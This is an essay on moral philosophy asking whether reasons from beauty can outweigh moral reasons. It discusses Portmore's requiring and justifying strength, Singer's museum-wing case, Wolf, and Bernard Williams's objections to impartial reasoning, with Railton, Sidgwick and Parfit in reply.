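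*Are there non-moral reasons?* (2008), a short blog post, makes a more general argument based on what it means for an act to be wrong. It says that someone who does what she has most reason to do has made no practical error, and it treats the claim that immoral acts are unjustified as a platitude. If both claims are right, nobody can have most reason to act wrongly, because reasons good enough to justify an act would show that it was not wrong.

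This argument supports moral rationalism, which Dorsey (2012) explains as the view that if morality requires us to do something, we have decisive reason to do it. This view does not imply that every moral reason defeats every other reason. As *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness* (2013) notes, overridingness is one of two possible explanations of moral rationalism. A rationalist can instead hold that non-moral reasons help determine what morality requires. Moral requirements would then always win, but only because a reason strong enough to defeat one would have prevented it from arising. On this explanation, beauty could defeat a moral reason without justifying an immoral act.

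Philippa Foot doubted that morality has even this much authority. According to Portmore, she held in 1972 that moral rules are like rules of etiquette, which give people reason to act only if they have some reason to follow them. A man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and he need not be irrational, because he may be pursuing his own purposes well.

Portmore replies that a cruel person may be consistent and still be ignoring good reasons not to be cruel. Foot's conclusion follows only if all our reasons depend on what we care about. In that case, someone who enjoyed torturing people and cared about nothing that counted against it would have no reason to stop. This is hard to accept, though some philosophers accept it because they find the theory more convincing overall. Foot's view would also give beauty no advantage over morality. On the same assumption,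 Paul would have a reason to save the painting only because he cares about it, and an indifferent museum guard would have no reason to save it.

### Fiona's two buttons

Portmore attacks overridingness with a case about money. Fiona is at her computer, about to send all her savings as the down payment on a house. If she clicks on a button marked "transfer", she gets the house. If she clicks on "donate", her savings go to Oxfam and bring considerable, perhaps life-saving, help to strangers in distant countries. We can put his argument in six steps:

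1. Fiona can either benefit herself or do more good for other people.
2. She may buy the house.
3. She may give the money away.
4. The strangers' need would require her to donate if nothing counted against it.
5. Her own interest in having the house is not a moral reason.
6. Her interest can still make it permissible to buy the house, although it cannot make it obligatory.

The first step only describes her choice. Most people firmly believe the second, third and fourth, and Portmore argues that anyone who keeps all three must accept the last two and give up overridingness.

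He defends the fourth step by changing the case. Suppose Fiona gets her house whichever button she clicks, but "donate" also causes a rich woman to give Oxfam an equal sum of her own, while "transfer" causes that sum to be burned. Clicking "transfer" would clearly be wrong, so the strangers' need is the sort of reason that can create an obligation. This reason doesn't weaken as donating becomes more expensive. If we raise the price from nothing to ten cents, then twenty, and so on up to Fiona's entire savings, the strangers still need help just as much, so something outweighs their need rather than cancelling it.

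For the fifth step, Portmore compares Fiona's interest with the pleasure of drinking a Coke. If I would enjoy one and pass it up for no reason, I am being foolish but not immoral. He considers the objection that we have duties to ourselves, such as a duty to develop our talents, and replies that these are not duties to benefit ourselves. He thinks it would have been wrong for Mozart to waste his gift, even if Mozart would have been just as well off as a mason, because the waste itself is wrong. This implies that an artistic gift can create a moral duty. The loss to Mozart's listeners might explain why the waste would be wrong, but Portmore does not mention them.

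The sixth step depends on a distinction between two kinds of strength. A reason's *requiring strength* is its power to make the alternatives wrong, and its *justifying strength* is its power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible. An act is permissible if the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons for each alternative have requiring strength.

Suppose the strangers' need has 60 units of both justifying and requiring strength, while Fiona's interest in the house has 80 units of justifying strength and no requiring strength. Buying the house is permissible because 80 is more than 60. Donating is also permissible because nothing requires her to buy the house. If her interest also had 80 units of requiring strength, donating would be wrong. If it had no justifying strength, buying the house would be wrong. She is free to do either only if her interest has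 more justifying strength than requiring strength.

Most people think that Fiona would still be free to buy the house or donate if the house were slightly nicer or the benefit to the strangers slightly larger. This suggests that the two reasons are not exactly equal, because if they were, a slight improvement to either option would make it wrong to choose the other.

If Fiona may buy the house, a non-moral reason has defeated a serious moral one, which contradicts overridingness. Someone who reasons impartially can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second step, as Kravinsky, who gave away a fortune and a kidney, presumably would have. Portmore's argument therefore does not refute impartial reasoning, but it shows that overridingness is very demanding when combined with even a modest duty to help strangers, and that people who find the demands excessive have a principled way to resist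 them.

The same distinction makes sense of acts that go beyond the call of duty. If Fiona gives away her savings, she does more than she has to, so she must also be allowed to do something morally worse. That would be impossible if it were always wrong to do what one has less moral reason to do. James Dreier suggested instead that justice creates obligations but kindness never does. The costless version of Fiona's choice counts against this. If Dreier were right, Paul, once inside the museum, would be allowed to leave the visitor behind for no reason at all.

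Portmore's view has difficulties of its own. Shelly Kagan objected to a similar theory on the grounds that if Fiona's reasons to buy the house outweigh the strangers' need, donating seems irrational, when we wanted to say that it is reasonable too. One answer is to apply the same distinction to reasons in general, as Joshua Gert did before Portmore adapted it. Fiona's own interests would then also make it rational to buy the house without making it irrational not to. Tucker (2021), in *Too far beyond the call of duty*, raises a problem about excessive sacrifice. Bernie jumps on a grenade and dies to spare somebody a mild burn. Many people who use moral rationalism to explain going beyond duty also say that Bernie may do this. Tucker argues that, given the usual defence of moral rationalism, they must either abandon the view or say that morality requires Bernie to stay safe. A curator who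 died to rescue a minor sketch would raise the same problem.

### From a house to a painting

Portmore's argument is about self-interest, and he extends it to all non-moral reasons in a sentence or two. Applying the argument to beauty depends on this extension, which needs more support than he gives it. Fiona is permitted to buy the house partly because donating would be such a large sacrifice for her. But if Paul saves the painting instead of the visitor, most of the harm falls on the visitor.

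We can test the extension with a case in which beauty benefits nobody. A teacher has promised to meet a student to discuss an exam. On the way, she sees rain blowing through a broken shutter onto a fine fresco in an abandoned chapel that nobody visits. Repairing the shutter will take an hour and leave her soaked, and she has no way to reach the student. She repairs it, misses the meeting, apologises and arranges another. I suspect most people would not think she acted wrongly, though some would want to know how important the meeting was. If they are right, a reason based on beauty has defeated a moral reason without any support from her own interests.

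Suppose the student has broken a wrist and is waiting for the teacher to drive him to hospital. It would be wrong to stop for the fresco, and much worse if he were bleeding to death. The fresco has enough justifying strength to defeat a minor promise, but we can infer very little from this about whether a far greater painting could defeat a far greater claim. Nobody knows whether the justifying strength of beauty increases as fast as the harm of leaving someone in pain or danger.

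The fresco also raises doubt about whether beauty is a non-moral reason. Suppose the teacher could have closed the shutter by touching a lever as she passed, without burdening anyone, and did not bother. Portmore defines a moral reason as a fact that makes an act what we morally ought to do, unless something defeats it. If she morally ought to have touched the lever, the fresco's beauty is a moral reason by this definition. It might be a weak kind that never creates an obligation, like Portmore's example of the reason to smile at a student in the hallway because it will cheer her up slightly. Or it might be strong enough to make it wrong to walk past without touching the lever.

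Whether beauty counts as a moral reason affects what its defender can claim about the fire. If beauty is a non-moral reason, it might permit Paul to save the painting but could never morally require him to. If it is a moral reason with requiring strength, Paul could in principle be morally required to save the painting, and overridingness would be no obstacle, because the conflict would be between two moral reasons. An impartial reasoner who gives beauty a positive weight in the calculation already treats it this way. But beauty would then have to outweigh the competing moral reason.

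People's answers to cases like these are evidence of common moral convictions, but we would need a carefully designed survey to learn much from them about beauty. A person who says she would save the painting might mean that saving it is permissible, that it is required, or only that she would do it. She might also be thinking of the painting's fame, price or popularity. A useful experiment would randomly assign participants to a case involving either a masterpiece or an equally famous and valuable historical document, keep the chances of rescue the same, and ask separately what is permissible and what is required. Even if the participants agreed, they could still be wrong.

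### Can there be most reason to do wrong?

In the cases so far, aesthetic reasons have defeated moral ones only by making an act permissible. Dale Dorsey thinks a stronger kind of defeat is possible. In *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016), he rejects moral rationalism, arguing that we do not always have to do what morality requires and that doing it can sometimes be a mistake, all things considered. If this applied to Paul, he could be morally required to save the visitor and still have most reason to save the Mona Lisa.

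Dorsey and Portmore disagree partly about blame. If beauty makes it permissible for Paul to leave the visitor, the visitor's family cannot justifiably accuse him of wronging anyone. If he acted wrongly but had most reason to do it, they can blame him, and he can accept that they are right while thinking that he ought to do the same again. This combination is uncomfortable, though it may describe how some people feel after a hard choice. A moral rationalist will call it unstable, because anyone who blames Paul is claiming that he should have acted differently.

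Some philosophers would reject this whole discussion because they think there is no neutral standard for what we have "most reason" to do. According to these *normative pluralists*, there is something Paul morally ought to do and something he aesthetically ought to do, but nothing he simply ought to do. In Portmore's example, I am losing a game of chess. Under the rules I must move my king, as a matter of etiquette I should resign, and in my own interest I should offer a draw before my opponent notices how well she is doing. Morally, I should break the rules and take out my phone, because I promised to text my wife. Pluralists think there is no further fact about what I should do beyond these verdicts.

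Portmore gives three replies. The first is that people rarely qualify the word "ought" in ordinary language. When he searched the *New York Times* website in March 2020, he found 820,437 results for "ought" but only one for "morally ought". This is weak evidence, since people often leave a standard unstated when everybody knows which one they mean. The second is that we can sensibly ask whether we ought to do what we morally ought to do, which would be an odd question if there were no unqualified "ought". The third is that we need some way to separate standards that matter from ones that don't, because anyone can invent a standard, such as a "many-books standard" by which an act is correct only if it involves touching at least three books.

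The third reply is the most convincing because it comes from a choice. If I have promised to help a student with her term paper but would prefer a nap, I ought to help her. But if I have just cracked a tooth, am in agony, and will have to pay thousands of dollars extra unless my dentist sees me this afternoon, I ought to go to the dentist instead. In both cases we seem to be comparing a moral reason with a self-interested one, and getting different answers.

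A pluralist can accept that these two cases are easy without accepting that every case has an answer. Beauty and welfare may sometimes be on a par, in Chang's sense, and so may aesthetic and moral reasons. King says that philosophers have done little work on how aesthetic reasons interact with other kinds of reasons, so Dorsey's possibility remains open for beauty. But it needs a convincing example, and the burning museum is not a good one, because few people who are sure that leaving the visitor would be wrong are also sure that Paul has most reason to do so.

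### A museum wing or a thousand cases of blindness

Choices about giving are better test cases than fires because many people face them and nobody has to decide in seconds. Singer's donor can give $100,000 towards a museum wing or use it to prevent a thousand cases of blindness from trachoma. Preventing one case costs as much as improving a hundred museum visits.

In the newspaper essay where he set out this choice, Singer imagined a demon who picks one in every thousand visitors to the new wing and blinds that person for fifteen years. He thought nobody sensible would go in. If he is right, a thousand improved visits are worth less than saving one person from fifteen years of blindness. At Singer's prices, the trachoma programme would then do at least ten times as much good as the wing. The wing would do more good only if an improved visit were worth a one in a hundred chance of going blind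 for fifteen years.

The demon example measures only what a visit is worth to the visitor. A wing also lets more people admire real works of art, which Moore thought valuable beyond the experience itself. In the earlier illustration, this raised the value of admiring a painting from 3 to 10. An increase of that size would not close a gap of more than ten to one, even if the visitors who refused to go in had ignored this extra value. The beauty of the paintings makes little difference to the comparison, because the new wing displays paintings that already exist. A donor who wanted to protect beauty for its own sake might do better to repair a leaking roof. Whiting similarly argues that we have demanding reasons to preserve aesthetic value, but he leaves open whether reasons to promote it only justify doing so.

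Even if the trachoma programme does far more good, the donor might still be permitted to choose the wing. To apply Portmore's framework, we need to consider three options, because she could also keep the money. The units are again invented.

| What the donor does with $100,000 | Justifying strength | Greatest requiring strength against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 120 | 100 | permissible |
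| Builds the wing | 40 | 100 | wrong |
| Prevents blindness | 100 | 0 | permissible |

Her own interests make it permissible to keep the money, but they do not favour the wing over the trachoma programme, since both donations cost her the same. Only the wing's value could justify choosing it over the programme, and in this example that value is not enough. The peculiar result is that it is wrong for her to build the wing but permissible to keep the money, although building the wing does more good. Joe Horton called this sort of puzzle the "all or nothing problem". In his example, a person may stay out of a collapsing building because going in would require a great sacrifice, but if he goes in, he may not save one child when he could save two with the same sacrifice. A sensible adviser would tell the donor that the trachoma programme is best, but that the wing is still better than a yacht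 if she will not consider the programme.

We could avoid the result by giving the wing more justifying strength. Perhaps the museum is the donor's ground project, Williams's term for a commitment that gives a person reason to go on living, and never extending it would be a real loss to her. If that adds 70 units, the total is 110 and the wing becomes permissible. But most of the wing's justifying strength would then come from her attachment. She would have the same permission to pay for a football stadium if she cared about football as much, so we would learn little about the authority of art.

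Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) is the best-known defence of spending time and money on such things. A moral saint, in her sense, is someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry cannot also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Wolf thinks his life would be strangely barren, and that most of us would not want it for ourselves or our friends. She concludes that we can reasonably judge how to live from a point of view other than morality's.

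This supports permission more than anything stronger. Wolf's saint does more than his duty, so a person who plays the oboe instead is usually declining something optional. Her argument also concerns whole lives. A life without music may be worse in important ways, but it does not follow that this $100,000 should go to a museum. The donor can read novels, visit galleries and learn the oboe, and still send the money to prevent blindness.

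Wolf's later paper "Good-for-Nothings" challenges Singer's method more directly. She observes that many good books and artworks could have gone unmade without leaving anyone worse off, since people would have read or looked at something else. A welfarist has to conclude that these works did no good. Wolf thinks they are still good, and that people are right to admire and preserve them. On her view, reading a great novel is often good for us because the novel is good, rather than the novel being good because it benefits us.

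If she is right, Singer's calculation leaves out something of value, but that value may be too small to change the result. We can believe that a great novel is worth admiring for its own sake and that another thousand copies would do less good than a thousand operations. Even if we are permitted to value art, and art is in fact valuable, we still have to work out how much good the next donation to it would do. A museum with rich supporters would probably build its wing anyway, in which case the donor's $100,000 adds less than a proportional share of the benefit.

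Effective altruists disagree about how much room this leaves for the arts. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer wrote that promoting the arts would be a worthy goal in a world that had overcome extreme poverty, but that giving to museums and opera houses is unlikely to do the most good today. Critics can object that if every generation had waited for poverty to end, there would be no Louvre. Singer can reply that he is advising donors about their next gift, not proposing to abolish art, and that people would go on making and paying for most art without charity. Critics can also object that a movement focused on measurable results will overlook how art changes what people notice and care about. This is a fair warning, but a benefit that is hard to measure may also be small.

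Such arguments have limits for both sides. If a critic shows that some neglected theatre or archive does more good than a health programme, an effective altruist can accept the argument and fund it. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Effective Altruism* (2022), calls this response "EA judo", because it turns a criticism of one way of doing the most good into an improvement of the method. It does not work against someone who grants that the health programme does more good but claims that she may support the theatre anyway. She needs a reason that can justify her choice even though it does less good, and she has to explain why that reason is strong enough to set against the people who will go blind without the programme.

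## What was Bernard Williams's objection to impartial reasoning?

Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British moral philosopher, thought that impartial reasoning cannot make proper sense of our attachments to things that are part of our lives. A donor who gives to a theatre, for example, may feel this attachment to it but not to a health programme that she grants would do more good. Williams attacked what The New York Review of Books calls the "moral point of view", from which we set aside our own aims and commitments, consider everyone's circumstances impartially, and decide what anyone in a given situation should do.

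Williams objected to making impartiality the basis of every decision. He did not reject fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he could accept the everyday impartiality of asking "How would you like it?", but only as one ethical consideration among many, with no fixed rank. He also did not think that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. He gave several arguments for his objection, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. It is possible to accept one and reject the others, though people often treat them as a single argument.

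### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defended the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Williams used two stories to argue against this view.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

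Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

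An impartial reasoner would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams objected that a utilitarian would find both answers obvious, and would reach them without considering that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. He wasn't offering two counterexamples, since he thought George should refuse but supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He later said that if the stories resonate, "it is not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition".

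Utilitarians leave this out because they accept what Williams called *negative responsibility*. On this view, if Jim knows that refusing to shoot will lead to a worse outcome, he is as responsible for that outcome as for anything he does himself, even though Pedro would fire the shots. Williams saw this as an extreme kind of impartiality. Many people agree that it doesn't matter morally whether a benefit goes to me or to someone else. A utilitarian adds that it doesn't matter who brings the benefit about.

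Williams relied on the difference between Jim's projects and Pedro's rather than on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which he thought was important but too unclear to settle hard cases. If Jim refuses, he does not make Pedro shoot anyone. Pedro has his own aims, and Jim's refusal gives Pedro an opportunity to pursue them. On the utilitarian view, other people's murderous aims can then determine what Jim has to do, just as their innocent aims can.

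### Why commitments are not just more data

A utilitarian wants people's projects to succeed, so people must have projects other than being good utilitarians. If everybody's only aim were to help others achieve their aims, nobody would have an aim to help with. Some projects are matters of taste, but others are what Williams called *commitments*, such as devotion to a person, a cause, a career or one's own genius. He noted that cultural and aesthetic interests can be either. For many people they are tastes, but some people pursue them more seriously than matters of taste, and in a way that expresses more of their character than the desire for food and shelter does.

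Williams objected that utilitarianism can require a man to give up a project he has built his life around because other people's projects outweigh it. The utilitarian will tell him that his satisfaction was already counted and was not large enough. Williams thought this was a reasonable thing to say about a taste, but he thought it absurd to expect someone to treat a project so central to his life as one dispensable satisfaction among others. That would separate the man from his own convictions as the source of his actions, and so it would be "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By "integrity" Williams meant wholeness, not honesty or moral purity.

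Williams objects to treating the betrayal of George's convictions as a harm to be weighed against the job's benefits, so a utilitarian can't answer him simply by giving those convictions more weight. Suppose that taking the job brings George's family 50 units of good and does another 30 by slowing the weapons research, while betraying his convictions does him 60 units of harm. He should accept, because 80 is more than 60. If we put the harm at 100 instead, he should refuse. But if the laboratory then offers a higher salary, worth another 30 to his family, the benefits come to 110 and he should accept after all, because the extra money is enough to outweigh his opposition to biological weapons.

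He also doubted that a utilitarian could consistently count George's distress. If taking the job is right, George feels bad because he wrongly believes that it isn't, so his distress is irrational from a utilitarian standpoint. Williams compared it with the feelings of a prejudiced majority who cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority. If the majority's discomfort counts, driving the minority out could be best. To avoid that conclusion, a utilitarian can ignore distress that rests on mistaken views, but must then ignore George's distress too.

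An obvious objection to refusing in Jim's case is that anyone who won't shoot is letting nineteen more people die so that he can feel clean. Williams admitted that this accusation of squeamishness is powerful, but replied that it works only on someone who already regards his revulsion as an unpleasant experience. Jim may instead regard it as his recognition that killing is wrong. He then needs to know whether he is right, and he can't find that out by measuring how unpleasant the revulsion is.

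A harder objection is that the captives have commitments too. One may be raising a daughter, and another may have spent thirty years carving saints for the village church. If it is so bad for Jim to act against his deepest convictions, it seems at least as bad for twenty people to lose everything they live for when Pedro shoots them. An impartial reasoner can count all of these losses. Williams could answer that Jim has to act from his own convictions, because nobody acts from everyone's convictions combined. That is true of how people act, but it does not show that Jim may let the captives die.

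Williams's argument from integrity is about how to reach a decision. It leaves open whether a person's commitments are good enough grounds for that decision. Williams seems to have accepted this limit. He wrote that considerations of integrity do not solve practical dilemmas by themselves, and that Jim should try to understand his reactions instead of discounting them or merely adding them in. Jim might ask, for instance, how far his objection to killing people is really an objection to their being dead.

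### Ground projects, good and bad

In "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams said more about why commitments matter. He had earlier distinguished two sorts of desire. If I am going to be alive next week, I would like to have enough to eat and no toothache, but these desires give me no reason to want to be alive then. A desire to see my children grow up, or to finish a symphony, does give me a reason. He called desires of this second sort *categorical*, and they make up a ground project. A ground project needn't be selfish or grand, and it can even be something a person would die for.

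Impartial reasoning could require someone to give up his ground project whenever that would do more good. Williams thought this demand can become unreasonable, because the person would be giving up, for the sake of a better world, the thing that gives him any interest in being in the world. He could not expect to lose this one good and go on enjoying the rest. Kravinsky, who gave away his fortune and a kidney, might be an exception if helping strangers was what he lived for.

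Williams's argument is most convincing when impartial reasoning would require a person to give up what gives their life meaning, so it covers fewer choices than it may seem to. A single donation seldom requires that. A pianist who gives the fee from one concert to a hospital, for example, has not given up music. People also recover from losing a ground project more often than the term suggests, as when an injured dancer becomes devoted to teaching.

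The theory seems to protect bad projects as well as good ones. A man may live for revenge, or for the triumph of his race. If the depth of his attachment is what makes it unreasonable to ask him to give it up, we seem to have no complaint against him. R. M. Hare, who taught Williams at Oxford, also worried about such people. Krishnan and Queloz (2022) recount in *The shaken realist* that Hare's theory had trouble with a fanatical Nazi so consistent that he accepts he should be killed if he were a Jew. Hare came to think that such a man would change his preferences if he reasoned properly. Williams had much less faith in argument, and wondered what a professor's justification would do "when they break down the door, smash his spectacles, take him away".

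Williams can answer the objection by separating what a man can reasonably be expected to give up from what other people have to tolerate. Even if the fanatic has nothing else to live for, his victims may resist him and the police may lock him up. Utilitarians have a similar problem, since they must count the fanatic's satisfaction as a benefit, even if the victims' suffering outweighs it. But Williams's answer implies that having a ground project does not make a man's actions morally permissible, since he can wrong people by going on even when it is unreasonable to expect him to stop. To defend someone who puts art before other people's welfare, we would have to appeal to the value of art as something worth living for, as well as to the depth of the person's devotion.

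### One thought too many

Williams took his best-known example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Fried looked for a principle that would justify saving her. Williams observed that the wife might have hoped her husband would be moved simply by the thought that she was his wife. If he also has to think that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many".

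The husband saves one life whether he rescues his wife or the stranger, so an impartial reasoner can agree that he may save his wife. The example is about his motive. On a modest reading, he shouldn't stop to consult a principle while she is drowning, which almost nobody would dispute. Williams seems to have meant the stronger claim that the husband needs no principle permitting him to act from love, even when he thinks about it calmly afterwards. He held that deep attachments to particular people cannot always express an impartial view, that they may sometimes conflict with it, and that without them our lives would contain too little to make us care about living.

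The ambitious reading becomes less convincing if there are fifty strangers in the other boat. A husband who saves his wife without a moment's doubt may be a loving man, but it isn't clear that he would be a worse husband if he wondered years later, as his wife might too, whether he had done right.

The example is also hard to transfer to art. The extra thought is wrong partly because it would hurt the wife to learn of it, since she wanted him to love her unconditionally. The Mona Lisa can't be hurt, so Paul doesn't let the painting down if he stops on the museum stairs to ask whether he may leave the visitor behind, and most people would think worse of him if he didn't ask. A lover of art can still say that her reason for listening to Schubert isn't that a principle permits it, and that anyone who listened for that reason would be missing the point of the music. This describes what it is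 like to love music, but it doesn't help us decide how much other people should suffer for it.

### Railton's traveller

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, tried to show that a consequentialist can love his wife in the ordinary way. A consequentialist judges acts by how good their results are, whatever he counts as good. In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), Railton describes Juan and Linda, a married couple who work in different cities. Linda sounds depressed on the phone, so Juan decides to make an extra trip to see her. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and this might well have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and any damage to the marriage. Juan goes because he loves her, but he also believes that a life with such attachments is morally defensible, and he would try to live differently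 if he stopped believing it.

Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Juan wants to live in the way that does the most good, but he does not assume that constant calculation is the best way to do it. People who love their families and care about their work are often happier and more useful than people who are always checking whether they are doing the most good. Juan can't stop loving on the weekends when acting on his love is inefficient, just as a pianist can't be wholehearted about her music only when she isn't needed elsewhere.

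For example, suppose that Juan's devotion makes his marriage worth 100 units of good a year, and that he forgoes another 30 by making trips he shouldn't. If he became a man who checked every trip, he would do the extra 30, but his marriage would suffer and be worth only 50, for a total of 80. It is therefore better for him to stay devoted, although each of those trips does less good than sending the money would have done.

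Like Mill and Hare, Railton treats the impartial rule as a standard of rightness, not a decision method. Parfit used the same distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing" because Clare acts wrongly by the consequentialist standard, but from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose.

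Williams had already attacked an earlier version of the distinction, in his half of Smart and Williams. Smart held that people should often act spontaneously or follow rules of thumb, even though only consequences make acts right. Williams asked why a utilitarian would ask which acts are right, if not to help people decide what to do. He compared rules of thumb to a gas company's policy of letting small billing errors through because checking each one would cost too much. The policy makes sense, but a clerk who has noticed an error has already spent the time the policy was meant to save, so he has no reason to leave the error alone. Similarly, if Juan notices that the trip will do less good than the well, he has no utilitarian reason to go.

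Railton has a good answer to this. Juan's love is a settled part of his character, and much more than a way to save time on calculation. If he cancelled the trip whenever he noticed a better use for the money, he would already be the calculating Juan. A consequentialist can therefore have deep commitments without being confused or conflicted about them.

Railton's reply is less successful at explaining why commitments matter. On his account, Juan's love is justified only as long as it is part of the most useful life he could lead. If drought became so severe that he would do more good as a calculating person, he ought to try to become one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought no one could coherently justify a life from the outside in this way while living it from the inside. "Coherently" seems too strong, because most of us can love someone and also admit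 that some facts would make it wrong to put that person first. But one can agree with Railton about this and still think that Juan's reason for visiting his wife has very little to do with how useful devoted husbands are.

### Who can take the point of view of the universe?

Williams developed this worry in his essay on Sidgwick's "point of view of the Universe". A theorist who takes up that point of view looks at his own character from outside and sees his loyalty, for example, as a device that tends to produce good results. He cannot see it that way while he is being loyal, because he is then thinking about his friend. Williams concluded that there is "simply no conceivable exercise" in which a person steps completely outside himself and evaluates everything that gives his life its substance, because he would have to set aside all the concerns he normally uses to evaluate anything.

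But we can examine our commitments without stepping completely outside them. A violinist can ask whether her practising has made her neglect her son, drawing on her love for him to answer. Later, she may draw on her love of music to ask whether she has become too anxious a mother. Similarly, a donor can compare a museum wing with an operation to prevent blindness while still loving art and having a favourite gallery. She needs only to recognise that a stranger's eyesight matters as much as her own. Williams is probably right that nobody can evaluate a whole life from no point of view at all, but impartial reasoning usually doesn't require that.

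Sidgwick was less confident about the point of view of the universe than his critics sometimes suggest. *A More Reasonable Ghost* notes that he came to find rational egoism, the view that each person should pursue his own greatest happiness, as defensible as utilitarianism. He was dismayed that practical reason seemed to conflict with itself. Williams would have located the conflict elsewhere, because George's opposition to biological weapons is neither impartial benevolence nor self-interest.

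In the same essay, Williams also objects to the secrecy that Sidgwick's view allows. Sidgwick thought that ordinary people might do more good by following common morality than by trying to be utilitarians. He accepted that it could then be right to do in private, or to recommend to a few, what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A small group would then understand why the rules are good, while everyone else would simply believe in them. In the book with Smart, Williams had compared such a group to colonial administrators who leave local customs in place. He thought a government of this kind would have to manipulate its citizens, and very probably coerce them too.

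The same split can occur within one person. A utilitarian who believes that blame is only a tool for changing behaviour can hardly blame himself wholeheartedly for betraying a friend, because he knows what he is trying to achieve by blaming himself. He has to accept the theory when he reflects and feel ordinary guilt in daily life, and he manages the second better if he forgets the theory.

Williams illustrated how far this could go with a deliberately silly example. The government of a utilitarian country notices that its citizens are becoming careless about consequences. It sets up a reservation for people with a strict Old Testament or magical morality, lets them live as they like, and secretly televises the worst results. The broadcasts frighten the viewers back into utilitarian habits. Most of what the people on the reservation do is now right by the utilitarian standard because of its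 good effects on the viewers. But the broadcasts work only if nearly all the viewers think these acts are wrong, and the people on the reservation think they are right for reasons no utilitarian accepts.

Williams argued that in the real world, too, the best results may come from people who do not think in a utilitarian way. If so, utilitarianism's fate "is to usher itself from the scene". He left open whether this makes the theory unacceptable or means only that nobody ought to accept it.

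Parfit thought that the second possibility would not count against the theory. He called a theory *self-effacing* if it tells us to believe some other theory instead. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and arranges for belief in the best theory to have bad effects, and he thought it would still be the best theory. He seems right that such a theory could still be true, but a person who wants to know how to live would get very little help from a theory he ought not to believe. The split between theorist and agent is therefore a reason to doubt that impartial reasoning is a good guide to living, and a weaker reason to doubt that it is the correct standard.

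Williams's prediction that we would soon hear no more of utilitarianism also looks doubtful. As Standpoint points out, utilitarianism has grown stronger, and most government policies have a utilitarian rationale. Even if few people apply it to their marriages, many evidently find some version of it usable at work.

### Reasons that reach the agent

Williams's most general argument is about what it is to have a reason. In "Internal and External Reasons", he claims that all reasons for action are internal, meaning that the agent could reach them by sound deliberation from what already motivates him. An agent's reasons can therefore differ from what he currently wants to do. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic may be about to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but actually contains petrol. He wants to drink it, but he has no reason to, because his own motives would lead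 him to put the glass down if he knew the facts.

Williams contrasts this with the story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his father and grandfather were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of clear thinking would lead him from his own concerns to a wish to enlist, Williams thinks the family's claim is false, however sincerely they make it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

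1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for him to do it for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did.
2. A consideration can explain what a well-informed person does only if it connects with something that motivates him, or that could come to motivate him through sound deliberation.
3. An external reason would have no such connection.
4. So an external reason could never explain what a well-informed person does, and there are no external reasons.

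If Williams is right, impartial morality does not automatically have authority over everyone. If a millionaire cares nothing about strangers, and no sound deliberation would lead him to care, it would be false to say that he has a reason to fund eye operations. We can still call him selfish and try to make him pay his taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we may be relying on a fiction when we blame such a person, because blaming him implies that he had a reason to act better.

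Very few people are like the millionaire. The encyclopedia discusses a bank robber who says he doesn't care about morality but probably wants to belong to society and to be loved, and these wishes can give him internal reasons not to rob banks. Singer's argument about the drowning child relies on a motive that nearly every reader has. Anyone who would wade into the pond already cares about a stranger's life, and Singer asks them to apply that concern consistently. So for most of us, the need of distant strangers provides an internal reason, and Williams's theory doesn't excuse us from weighing it. It wouldn't excuse Paul either, unless he were completely indifferent to the visitor.

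Kantians argue that every rational agent has motives that lead to morality, simply by being rational. Williams allowed that this would be a limiting case of internal reasons, so his theory doesn't rule it out, but he rejected the Kantian argument on other grounds.

Parfit rejected the theory itself. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines a man who will lose many years of happy life unless he takes some medicine. The man knows this and has reasoned about it carefully and without mistakes, but still has no wish to take the medicine. On Williams's view, he has no reason to take it. Parfit thought the man obviously has a strong reason, because the extra years of happy life count in favour of taking it whether or not he cares about them.

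Many people will agree with Parfit about the medicine. Williams would ask what we add by saying that the man has a reason to take it, beyond saying that he would be better off if he did and that we wish he would. If thinking clearly could never lead him to take it, he seems to have made no mistake that he could discover. Parfit would answer that the man's mistake is failing to care about something worth caring about. Of the four steps, Parfit would reject the assumption that a reason must be able to explain what people do, because he thought of reasons as facts that count in favour of acts. He came to suspect that he and Williams had been using the word "reason" for different concepts. If so, both could be right about the medicine, and neither's answer would settle the question the other was asking.

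Neither side of the dispute favours beauty over morality. On Williams's view, as on Foot's, whether either gives someone a reason to act depends on what that person cares about. If Parfit is right, both beauty and the suffering of strangers could give reasons even to people who feel nothing for them.

### What this gives to a lover of art

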